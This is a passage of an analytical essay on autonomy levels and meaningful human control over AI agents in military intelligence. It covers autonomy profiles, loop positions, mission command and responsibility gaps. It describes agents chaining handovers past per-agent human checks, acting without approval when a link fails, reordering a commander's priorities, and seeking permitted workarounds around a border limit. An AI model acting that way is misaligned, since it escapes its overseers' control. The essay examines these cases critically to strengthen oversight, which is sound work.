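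On this scale, the replanning agent is at level 4 for the radar pass and close to level 5 for the archive search. The definition of a user causes a problem for the agents that task one another, because Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". That suits software engineers, who need to describe one program calling another. In a headquarters, however, an agent moving a drone could count as supervised, at level 4, when only another agent had approved the move. The second agent can catch errors, but no person would be accountable for the approval.

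They do consider networks of agents, and expect a mixture of levels, or many level 2 agents, to work better than having every agent at level 1 or every agent at level 5. Level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find the system hard to steer, debug or audit. This expectation is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

The proposed test of an agent's level is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more and more user involvement until the agent meets a set standard. The level is determined by the least involvement the agent needs to meet it. This is closer to a measure of the agent's capability than of the permission its designers have given it. An agent able to redirect drones unaided would score level 5 even if its commander had forbidden it to do so.

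### Adaptation

bidt compares three definitions that focus on what a system can change about itself during use. They differ on who sets the system's goal. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes an autonomous system as capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention or oversight. The German academy acatech requires a system to reach a goal that someone else has set, adapting to the situation without detailed programming. In a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, goals also come from outside the system, either from a human operator or from another system with which it communicates.

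The replanning agent is not autonomous under the international standard. It changes its sensors and its sequence of steps, but its goal is still to establish whether one vehicle is a launcher. It would qualify if it dropped that goal and began mapping every military unit in the province, which a commander would regard as a fault. Goncharuk wants systems to be able to determine their own missions within five years, but few intelligence staffs would knowingly grant that freedom. The American framework is a better fit for the agents that task one another, since it allows one system to receive its goal from another.

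Adaptation differs from response. The second camera points in a new direction each time something moves, but it always follows the same rule. The replanning agent changes its plan. Other software makes lasting changes to its methods. For example, an agent might store a note that fuel deliveries are a reliable sign of launchers and use it in every later inquiry. Lasting changes matter more to a commander because the system that staff tested in March may behave differently in June.

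Adaptation alone cannot define autonomy. A classifier that retrains itself every night on analysts' corrections adapts, but it only attaches labels to pictures and has no choice about how to do so. An agent could also choose its own means without adapting, by drawing up an original plan from a broad goal and following it to the end unchanged.

### A profile in place of a single label

Each of these definitions captures something a commander needs to know, and a working definition can combine them. An intelligence system is autonomous in a given function to the extent that it may choose how to perform that function, within stated limits, without a person's approval of each step. Five entries describe that freedom:

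- **Function.** This is the job, stated narrowly enough for a person to tell whether the system has done it. "Label vehicles in drone images" is narrow enough, and "support targeting" is not.
- **Permitted scope.** This covers the data, sensors, networks, area and period of time the system may use, and what it must do if it loses contact.
- **Freedom over means.** The means may be fixed, chosen from a menu or open. Alberts draws a similar line between simple decisions, which select from ready-made alternatives, and complex ones, which require someone or something to generate the alternatives first.
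- **Adaptation.** The system may be barred from changing anything, allowed to change its plan for the current task, or allowed to change its methods for later tasks too. A change of goal always goes back to a person.
- **Interval between human checks.** This is the longest the system may run before a person with the power to stop or correct it examines its work. Approval by another agent does not count.

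The interval may need to be measured in actions instead of time, since an agent can run thousands of searches in an hour.

The linked cameras and the scheduled search have fixed means and do not adapt, so they are automation even if nobody checks them for a year. The replanning agent has open means and may change its plan, so it has autonomy in its inquiry. For the agents that task one another, each function needs its own entries, and the network needs a further set because short intervals between checks on individual agents do not guarantee a short interval for the chain. If analysts check every agent every four hours, a detection can still pass through three agents in under a minute, so a drone may move and a warning may be ready long before anyone's next check.

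### The profile of one network

The profile below illustrates the settings a network supporting the port landing might have. The right settings depend on other considerations, such as whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Stage and function | Permitted scope | Freedom over means | Adaptation | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction:** break the commander's question into narrower ones | The written question about missiles near the port | Open | None after approval | An officer approves the list before use |
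| **Collection:** schedule one drone and propose satellite passes | The commander's side of the border, for 24 hours. The drone returns if it loses contact | Open | May change the plan | Every four hours for the drone, and before each satellite request |
| **Processing:** label vehicles in images | Images of the port and the forest | Fixed | None during the operation | An analyst reviews each "launcher" label within an hour and a sample of the other images daily |
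| **Analysis:** search for related reports and draft an assessment | The archive, without power to alter it | Open | May change the plan but may not store new methods | An analyst reviews every draft before release |
| **Dissemination:** send warnings | Ships on a named list. Unreviewed warnings carry the word "unconfirmed" | Menu of three message forms | None | An officer reviews the log every hour |
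| **Target nomination** | Closed to agents | None | None | A person writes every nomination |
| **Whole network:** pass findings and requests between agents | Only the functions above | Open | May change the order of work | A person looks after two handovers |

Suppose cloud covers the forest road at two in the morning. The collection agent moves the drone's flight to three o'clock and chooses a lower route. It can do this without approval because the route stays on the permitted side of the border and the profile allows a change of plan. It also drafts a request for a radar satellite, but the duty officer must approve that request.

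At ten past three the classifier labels a vehicle "launcher". A warning marked "unconfirmed" goes to the ships at once, and the analysis agent begins searching the archive. It finds an intercept that places a missile unit nearby and asks the collection agent for another drone pass. The finding has now been handed over twice, from the classifier to the analysis agent and then to the collection agent, so an analyst has to review it before the drone turns back. Without that rule, given in the last row of the table, the agents could send one another requests all night while each stayed within its own limits.

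The profile also lets the staff see a weakness before the operation begins. An analyst has up to an hour to review a "launcher" label, but the warning goes out immediately, so a ship's captain may act for most of that hour on a label no person has reviewed. The staff might accept this for a ship, which can move away or prepare its defences, but they might not accept it for an aircraft crew looking for launchers to attack. They can settle this by deciding who receives the warning. Saying that the network "has a human in the loop" would have been true of several of its functions but would have hidden this gap.

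The entry for processing also covers missed launchers. An analyst who checks the daily sample of other images has some chance of finding a launcher that the classifier mislabelled, though possibly too late to protect the ships in the port.

### Whether commanders can use a profile

An obvious objection is that commanders in the middle of an operation have no time to study a table. Earlier attempts to cover the risks thoroughly support it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy's research office, lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, too many for anyone to work through while a launcher is moving. The questions, sorted into 13 groups, range from legal accountability and audit logs to whether a mission has lasted so long, or spread so far, that the original risk assessment no longer holds.

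Most of that work should be done earlier, by other people. Stumborg and colleagues want procurement staff to turn the questions into contract requirements that engineers can test, and commanders to use the questions as a checklist before an operation. The work on a profile could be divided in the same way. Engineers would establish what the system can do, the intelligence staff would propose the entries, and the commander would settle the few that carry real risk. Commanders already work this way when they decide in advance which targets are time-sensitive.

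A commander told that a network operates "at level 4" still has to ask what it does, where, with which sensors and for how long, so a single level would save little time even though it is quicker to read. The Pentagon's advisers were impatient with definitions, but they wanted designers to divide functions explicitly between people and computers and to let that division change with the phase of a mission. A profile can do both, for instance by shortening the intervals once the landing begins.

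A more serious difficulty is that no staff could write a profile for every agent that users build. Each entry would have to cover a function instead, so that every agent that schedules drones has the same limits, whoever built it. Software would also have to enforce those limits by blocking access to anything outside the permitted scope. Feng and colleagues propose a related measure, a digital certificate from an outside body that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it when either changed. A military profile would go out of date in the same way, and a busy staff might well copy last month's profile instead of updating it.

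A profile also does not show that the checks take place. SAE International treats the person at the wheel of a level 3 car as responsible for taking over even if they have fallen asleep, because the level describes the system's design, not the person's behaviour. Similarly, an entry requiring an analyst to review every draft does not show that the analyst does so.

For everyday use, a profile can be as short as a spoken order. A commander might tell a collection officer to watch the forest road until dawn using only the drone, stay on this side of the border, change the route as the weather requires, ask before requesting a satellite, and report every four hours. That order contains all five entries, and officers already give orders like it without finding them complicated.

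## Meaningful human control

A profile states when a person must check a system, but that person may be unable to check it properly. An analyst with thirty seconds and no access to the evidence may approve whatever appears on the screen. Such a check falls short of meaningful human control, the usual name for the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. Campaigners devised the standard for weapons, and those who use the phrase still disagree about how much understanding is enough, who must have it, and whether anyone must be able to intervene while the system is running.

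### A campaigners' phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy. A British minister had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft doing intelligence work, searching an area for a type of target and reporting what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

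Article 36 replied that someone always sets the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. It called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- **Information.** Operators and planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects, and they know why anyone or anything has proposed a specific object as a target.
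- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The information requirement extends to intelligence work, because someone must know why the vehicle on the forest road is considered a launcher. But it applies only once someone is planning an attack, so it does not address launchers that the software has missed.

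By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, gives one reason in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Governments could not predict future machines, so they concentrated on the human, the one element of war that does not change. The phrase's vagueness probably helped too, since hardly anyone would argue against meaningful control.

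The phrase also became less specific as it spread. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then meant control over weapon systems in general, and others meant control over particular functions. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found a deeper disagreement over whether the standard is a way to comply with the existing laws of war or a new requirement that even a lawful weapon could fail. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition.

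### Position in the loop

Many policies describe control by a person's place in a "loop", the sequence in which a system senses, selects an action and acts. Suppose software proposes to move a drone from the harbour to the forest road:

- **In the loop.** The drone stays where it is until an officer approves the move. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale for decisions.
- **On the loop.** The drone leaves unless an officer stops it, often within a time limit. This is level 6.
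- **Out of the loop.** The drone leaves, and no officer can approve the move beforehand or stop it afterwards. Some writers say "off the loop".

These terms describe when a person can act, but not what the person understands. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That person is in the loop but does not control the weapon in any useful sense. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see also presses a button based on sensor readings. Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot in control, however, because the pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire.

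*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that a person in the loop may still lack meaningful control. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most, or may lack the information or mental capacity to respond well. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that simply names someone as responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

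Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the human in the loop may be "ornamental". Rules that require a human in the loop tend not to account for that person's skills and weaknesses, and they focus on the last step of a decision rather than the preparation of the data. This focus matters a great deal in intelligence, where most of the work comes earlier.

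### Three conditions drawn from practice

Horowitz and Scharre examined how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use force, and looked for what those cases have in common. They arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
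3. Proper design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon's use.

Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. The committee wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to call off any attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back either. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Crews control such a system by setting its rules of engagement, switching it on and supervising it.

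No one person needs to have all the information. A pilot may rely on the planners and lawyers who chose the target, and they are responsible for their part. Horowitz and Scharre insist that this reliance is not "blind trust".

Because they assume that accepted practice is controlled and define control to fit it, their definition could not show that accepted practice already leaves pilots with too little understanding. Their emphasis on lawfulness also suits intelligence poorly. Sending out a mistaken assessment is seldom illegal, so an analyst could know enough to act lawfully but too little to judge whether the assessment is true.

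### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the moral philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when the way they reached it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop people from acting on good reasons, and brainwashing can make them act on someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way its users reach a decision, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

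The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. One can test this by asking whether the output would have changed if the facts had been different. They describe a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A launcher detector might similarly learn to recognise forest tracks, and nobody would notice until it mistook a timber lorry parked under the trees for a launcher.

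The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. Suppose the programmers know a system's limits but consider the commander responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. This creates a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements.

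Tracing also creates duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Users must check that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat cannot respond to the moral reason for warming a room when a sick colleague visits, yet its owner plainly controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat serves the reasons its owner actually has. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is in control, because the weapon serves the commander's actual reasons. This reply preserves the condition but makes it easier to meet, and it leaves open whose reasons are relevant.

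### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof (2019) argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. The earlier blog version, which draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, illustrates this argument with the example of an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain.

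Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot flies to within the bomb's range of the compound. The weather hides the compound, so the pilot typically does not confirm it by eye. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals. The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or analyse the law at any point.

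Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control over a routine air strike is distributed among the people who set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate civilian harm and decide on restrictions. Someone who looked only at the pilot might therefore think such control was missing. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* also includes a weapon's designers and the planners who first allow it into a campaign.

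Distributed control is a realistic description of intelligence work, since no single officer carries out the whole cycle. However, everyone may assume that someone else has checked a photograph, so that control is formally shared but no one exercises it. The tracing condition partly addresses this by requiring a particular person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. AI agents increase the danger because each step they take over removes one of the people a pilot relies on to check the intelligence.

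### Bounded autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), Schraagen argues that machines can be autonomous and still be under human control. He adapts the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason sensibly but only within a simplified picture of the world. In his view, machines likewise operate independently only within a simplified model and within limits that people have set.

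Schraagen therefore distinguishes "platform autonomy" from "mission autonomy". Platform autonomy is the machine's capacity to select and attack targets by itself. Mission autonomy covers what the machine is to do and under which constraints, and despite the term, people decide both. In the port profile, people set the border that the drone must not cross (mission autonomy), and the drone chooses its route (platform autonomy). People exercise control by defining the mission before they activate the machine, and also through design, testing, training and reviews after use. Schraagen thinks this can be better control than giving an exhausted operator a few seconds to approve a strike.

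Schraagen's position depends heavily on testing, because limits give people control over a machine only if it stays within them in the field. He acknowledges the difficulty with the example of a coalition commander who has to decide whether to use a system that another country developed. Experts say they have tested it thoroughly, but the tests may not resemble the battlefield, and nobody can explain the system's workings in the time available. Unless the situation is completely routine, he writes, the commander will have to decide with fundamentally incomplete knowledge.

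### Control without the power to intervene

Wood goes further and argues that people can control a weapon that nobody is able to stop after launch. His argument has five steps:

1. Machines do not decide anything. They turn inputs into outputs, and agency belongs to the people who use them.
2. People control many tools that they cannot call back or aim exactly. A grenadier does not choose where each fragment goes, and a gunner cannot recall a shell.
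3. Users can narrow what a system is able to do before they release it, by limiting its hardware, its area and hours of operation, and the objects it may attack.
4. If users understand a system well enough to foresee its likely effects, and limit it accordingly, it carries out an intention they have already formed. Wood calls this a "will-extending" system.
5. Meaningful control lies in this link between a person's intention and the machine's effects, so it does not require the power to intervene.

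Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A careful user sends it out at night, when farmers and builders are unlikely to be at work. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the user has still exercised control, because they knew of the risk and acted to reduce it. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know their equipment, and he excludes machines that keep learning in the field.

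Article 36 had already rejected this position, writing that setting parameters was not enough. Wood answers that demanding control over every individual attack is a "ban in disguise" that would also outlaw missile defences few people object to. Heather Roff, who later developed the concept with Richard Moyes of Article 36, gives Wood some support. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she says that Moyes's arguments never entailed physical control over a weapon.

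The most serious objection concerns the delay between programming a weapon and its selection of targets. Eggert, whom Schraagen quotes, points out that people may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine selects the individual targets later, and the earlier programming does not put it under human control then. Suppose a user sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and one crew surrenders after the launch. The weapon still attacks that crew's vehicle, although the user no longer wants it to.

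Schraagen replies to Eggert that a gap between people's constraints and a machine's behaviour is a sign of poor testing. That reply does not apply here, because the weapon has kept to its constraints but the facts have changed. Wood's comparison with the grenadier is a better reply. Anyone who throws a grenade into a building accepts that a civilian may be inside. But the comparison supports responsibility for taking a risk more clearly than it supports control. A grenade explodes within seconds, whereas a drone may search for hours, and the facts can change more over a longer delay. Wood says that longer distances and delays will probably require more precautions. His argument is convincing for short, narrow and well-understood tasks. It is much weaker for an AI agent that can choose its own means for a week, because its users cannot foresee most of what it will do.

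Wood is stricter about software that only gives advice. He calls decision-support systems the archetype of "will-offloading". The machine gives its recommendation first, which influences everything the person thinks afterwards, and people who trust the machine more than themselves begin to defer to it. In Wood's view, they then lack meaningful control even if they still make every final decision. He allows that good design and training can prevent this. His claim is about how people tend to behave, so its strength depends on how often reviewers actually defer.

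### An assessment whose sources the analyst cannot inspect

Suppose an agent at the port drafts a high-confidence assessment that the vehicle on the forest road is a launcher. The draft cites a satellite image, an intercept and an informant's report. The analyst on duty lacks clearance for the intercept and the informant's report, and the software shows only a summary of the image analysis. The draft is well written and fits what the analyst expected. The analyst approves it, and it goes to the commander's staff.

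A human is in the loop, since the draft could not proceed without approval. But the analyst cannot tell whether the informant was only repeating the satellite warning, which would be circular reporting, where one source is mistaken for two.

The assessment is most likely to count as controlled under the bounded autonomy account. If engineers have tested the agent on similar questions and the staff have decided which archives it may search, people exercised control before the analyst saw the draft, and the analyst's signature adds little. This conclusion would not hold if the enemy had planted false reports of a kind the tests did not include.

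On Ekelhof's account, the answer depends on the rest of the process. The analyst, like the pilot in the rain, approves something without seeing the evidence. The pilot could rely on officers who had examined the target. Similarly, the analyst's approval is part of a controlled process if cleared officers have examined the intercept and the informant's report, or will do so before anyone acts on the assessment. If those officers read only the agent's draft, nobody has examined the sources.

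The assessment as it stands does not meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions for meaningful human control, because the analyst's decision is conscious but uninformed. They accept that a pilot who relies entirely on sensors can be in control, but a pilot can learn how a radar fails. Learning how an agent fails is far harder, because it may search the archive differently each time. Horowitz and Scharre would have reason to consider the assessment under control if a cleared colleague vouched for the sources and the analyst knew from testing how often the agent was wrong on such questions.

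Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, the agent is also not under meaningful human control, though the conditions place less of the blame on the analyst. The agent may be tracking the truth, but people must be able to demonstrate and verify this, and the analyst cannot. The tracing condition also fails if the engineers consider the analyst responsible for the assessment but the analyst does not understand how the agent produced it. The software's designers also made the assessment unduly difficult for the analyst to check by hiding the image analysis. A supervisor who could open the sources, understood the agent and accepted responsibility would satisfy the tracing condition, even if the analyst still could not see the sources.

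Wood's account most firmly denies that the analyst has meaningful control. The agent reached its conclusion first and the analyst deferred to it, which is will-offloading no matter who signs the report. On this account, a carefully limited weapon that nobody can recall may be under better control than a report awaiting a signature. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* similarly warns that oversight may be illusory when a person relies on the same inputs as the machine. The analyst at the port has even less to go on than the machine. But the warning is too strong as a general rule, because an analyst who reads the same intercepts as the agent can still catch a faulty inference, though not a forged intercept.

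Some practical changes would satisfy most of these accounts. A second officer with the right clearance could examine the sources and sign for them by name. The analyst could write down a provisional judgment before reading the agent's draft. The software could also show how the sources depend on one another. For example, it can reveal that the informant's story came from the satellite warning without identifying the informant. If none of this is possible, the staff should mark the assessment as unreviewed and send it unsigned, because a signature would lead the commander to believe someone had checked it.

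## Delegation to machines under a commander's intent

Schraagen and Wood both hold that people control a machine through the limits they set before it starts work. Officers already direct human subordinates in much the same way, and some argue that this will work for software too. One of them, the defence technology columnist Joey Gagnard, writes in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that a commander can hand control to a machine and still retain command.

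By definition, an order to a machine transfers neither the commander's lawful authority nor responsibility for the result. It is less certain that the commander still directs events. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and initial conditions, and control as changing those conditions as the situation develops. Under that definition, moving the port's only drone from the harbour to the forest is control. An agent permitted to move the drone could overturn the commander's priorities during the night, and the commander would be responsible for a change that no person had decided on.

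### Mission command among people

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. Western armies trace it to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. According to the U.S. Army, German practice required leaders to adapt to what they saw for themselves, even if that meant violating earlier orders.

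It would be reckless to give strangers that much freedom. Years of shared training give officers a common vocabulary and similar habits, so a commander can predict roughly what a subordinate will do. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, add that anyone who takes over from a fallen leader must grasp the purpose at once and carry on.

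Commanders and subordinates also have to understand each other. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the commander's intent, and commanders to deliver it in person where possible so that soldiers can ask what it means. Subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to stand by the outcome.

Commanders learn from reports how subordinates are using their freedom. Grant asked to see Sherman's plan early, and a modern officer gives a "back brief", explaining the plan to the commander before starting. A commander can also retrain or dismiss an officer who abuses delegated authority, and a court can punish one who commits a crime.

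All of this lets the commander's intent be short, because the subordinate already knows most of what it omits. According to the Army's manual, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, introduced the phrase to describe a way of keeping people responsible for systems that act too fast, too slowly or in too great a number for anyone to follow. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want once they can no longer decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" after working through the system's likely decisions in a simulation, slowed down for cyber defences and sped up for long undersea patrols. As with the medical version, a directive written in calm conditions may not fit the emergency that arises.

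Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, keep the phrase but build on mission command instead. They want it to replace "meaningful human control" for all military AI, including systems that are not weapons. Their case has five premises:

1. Control conflicts with autonomy. A supervisor who oversees and can interrupt every action gives up the speed for which the force bought the machine.
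2. An enemy will attack the link between supervisor and machine, so a force that needs constant supervision is fragile.
3. Armed forces already assign responsibility through command and its shared rules, and do not rely on one person's ability to stop a machine.
4. Machines can meet most of the principles of mission command.
5. People decide to build and deploy every system, so a chain of human responsibility always exists.

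The second premise is the strongest, as Russian jamming in Ukraine has shown. The first is weaker because it assumes that meaningful human control requires direct oversight and the power to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre do not set this requirement, and Wood expressly rejects it. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would count as control on either account.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence. In 2020 the security scholar Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He answered "no" for mutual trust, "yes" for accepting risk, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Based on a story they wrote, Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed answers to "yes", two of them with a qualification.

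In the story, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves when the message arrives, with the vehicle already on its way. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative, the quality armies want in a junior officer.

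The commander's order did not specify whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply, or what it should do without a link. The detour turns out well because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the scenario that way. A drone that treated its limits the same way could cross the neighbour's border at the port because the link was down and the shortcut was small. Moltke's officers could sometimes break an order to serve its purpose, but their commanders had good reason to trust them to know which orders they could break.

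### Which supports an AI agent has

Agents' competence is uneven in a way that human competence seldom is. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders can safely assume that a staff officer who can plan a month of reconnaissance can also read a map, but they can't make that kind of assumption about an agent, so Nichols wants them to certify agents task by task. Richard and colleagues point out that even then, the test results can go out of date if the agent has a lasting memory.

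Understanding is harder to establish. An agent can give a back brief as fluent as Sherman's, but a language model can restate an order correctly and still act on a mistaken reading of it. Its later behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. When the system Richard and colleagues describe reorders priorities across several headquarters, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. A commander who doubts a human officer can ask for reasons and weigh them against years of acquaintance. An agent's reasons are more generated text, though a log of what it searched and when would help.

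People understand some things that never appear in an order. According to AUSA, the Association of the U.S. Army, Bunker observed that machines do not grasp honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a "functional" model of the mission is enough. They also acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that nobody has yet defined what a machine's understanding would consist of. They still rate the principle of shared understanding "yes", which seems hard to justify without that definition.

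Of the practices that support delegation to human officers, reporting transfers best to machines. An agent can record every step, and fatigue or embarrassment will not stop it from sending a report. But a good officer also calls headquarters when something seems odd, even if no specific rule comes to mind. An agent may do this too, though a commander can count on it only for conditions that somebody has written down and tested.

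Nichols argues that tasks pass down a chain of agents but answerability does not, because an agent has no career to end. Commanders can withdraw or retrain an agent instead of punishing it, which may prevent a repetition. But punishment also influences everyone who sees it, even if software without ambition or fear arguably needs no deterrent itself. Punishment also works on individuals who fail separately, whereas a thousand agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake at once.

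### An order for the launcher search

Whatever the commander cannot take for granted has to go into the order. Gagnard's example of a harmless order tells a machine to reconnoitre a defined area in order to identify the enemy, and leaves everything else unstated. A fuller order for the search near the port might look like this:

```
task:       find and report launchers that could fire on the port
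purpose:    keep the harbour usable for ten days;
            keep the neighbouring state out of the war
area:       forest box F1; drone stays 5 km or more inside the border
time:       0200 to 0800
tools:      drone 2; image classifier; archive (read only)
ask_first:  any satellite request (duty officer)
never:      cross the border; nominate a target;
            enter another computer network
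report:     at once if "launcher" scores 0.80 or more;
            otherwise every 2 hours
stop_if:    no link to the duty officer for 10 minutes (drone returns);
            two handovers between agents without human review
```

Software can enforce part of a commander's instructions without relying on the agent's judgment. Richard and colleagues describe programs that check each action when the model's output becomes a command to a tool, and block any that breaks a written rule. Such a program can compare a drone's planned route with a border and block the flight if the route crosses it. It cannot check whether the flight serves the commander's purpose, because a goal in ordinary language is less specific than the properties a program can check.

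| Line of the order | What software can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Nothing, until somebody defines a launcher and lists the missiles' ranges | Whether a decoy, an empty launcher or a reloading truck counts |
| Purpose | Nothing | Which aim comes first when the two conflict |
| Area | The drone's position | Whether its camera may look across the border |
| Tools | Which tools the agent uses | What it uses them for |
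| Never | Any use of the nomination system | Whether "launcher, stationary, exposed for 20 minutes" is a nomination in all but name |
| Report | A score of 0.80 or more | What to do about three sightings of one vehicle at 0.75 |
| Stop | The length of the silence | Nothing, so the drone leaves even if it has just found a launcher |

The line on tools permits more than it appears to, because the agent can do whatever its tools allow, whether or not the commander meant to authorise it. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between rear areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the same class and try only one. At the port, "move drone 2" covers both shifting the drone from one stretch of forest to the next and taking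 it off the road just as the landing craft come within range.

Suppose a launcher is found at five in the morning and drives towards the border. The drone following it reaches its 5-kilometre limit, and the checking program turns it back. A human collection manager would probably conclude that the neighbour's neutrality matters more than one launcher, and would telephone to make sure. The agent has two purposes but no ranking of them, so it might report the loss and stop, or it might look for another permitted way to keep watching, such as a camera angled across the border. Armies praise this second kind of response as initiative. The commander could rule it out by adding a line to the instructions, but would have to think of the possibility first.

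The order would therefore be safer if it specified which limits the agent may adjust. The agent could be allowed to change the reporting interval if it explains why, but the border should be an absolute limit enforced by software. Ranking the two aims would settle the case of the fleeing launcher, and the commander should be the one to rank them.

### Responsibility when the order goes wrong

Suppose instead that the agent's report is wrong, and an aircraft attacks a timber lorry and kills its driver. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders liable for their forces' crimes on much the same terms as Australia's criminal code, but also covers commanders who should have known about the crimes. That liability requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which software cannot do. A prosecutor would therefore have to base the case on the commander's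 own conduct, for which the treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who carelessly fields a poor agent could face less risk of prosecution under the statute than one who carelessly supervises a platoon that commits crimes. Calling agents subordinates does not remove that difference, although national law and military discipline may punish carelessness in other ways.

A broader worry is the responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Devitt says one condition is the ability to foresee the consequences, but an agent that chooses its own means may cause harm that nobody foresaw. The commander did not order the harm, the engineers built what the contract specified, and the testers passed a system that worked in their tests. Each may have a fair excuse, and the agent itself cannot be blamed.

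Hepworth and colleagues answer that no gap exists, because deployment always results from a sequence of human decisions. That shows people were involved, but not that any of them meets Devitt's conditions. A better answer is that foresight can be general. A commander who knows that the agent sometimes mistakes lorries for launchers can foresee that it may attack a lorry, even if not which one, and is to blame for taking that risk without a check. The gap is then limited to kinds of harm that no careful person could have expected.

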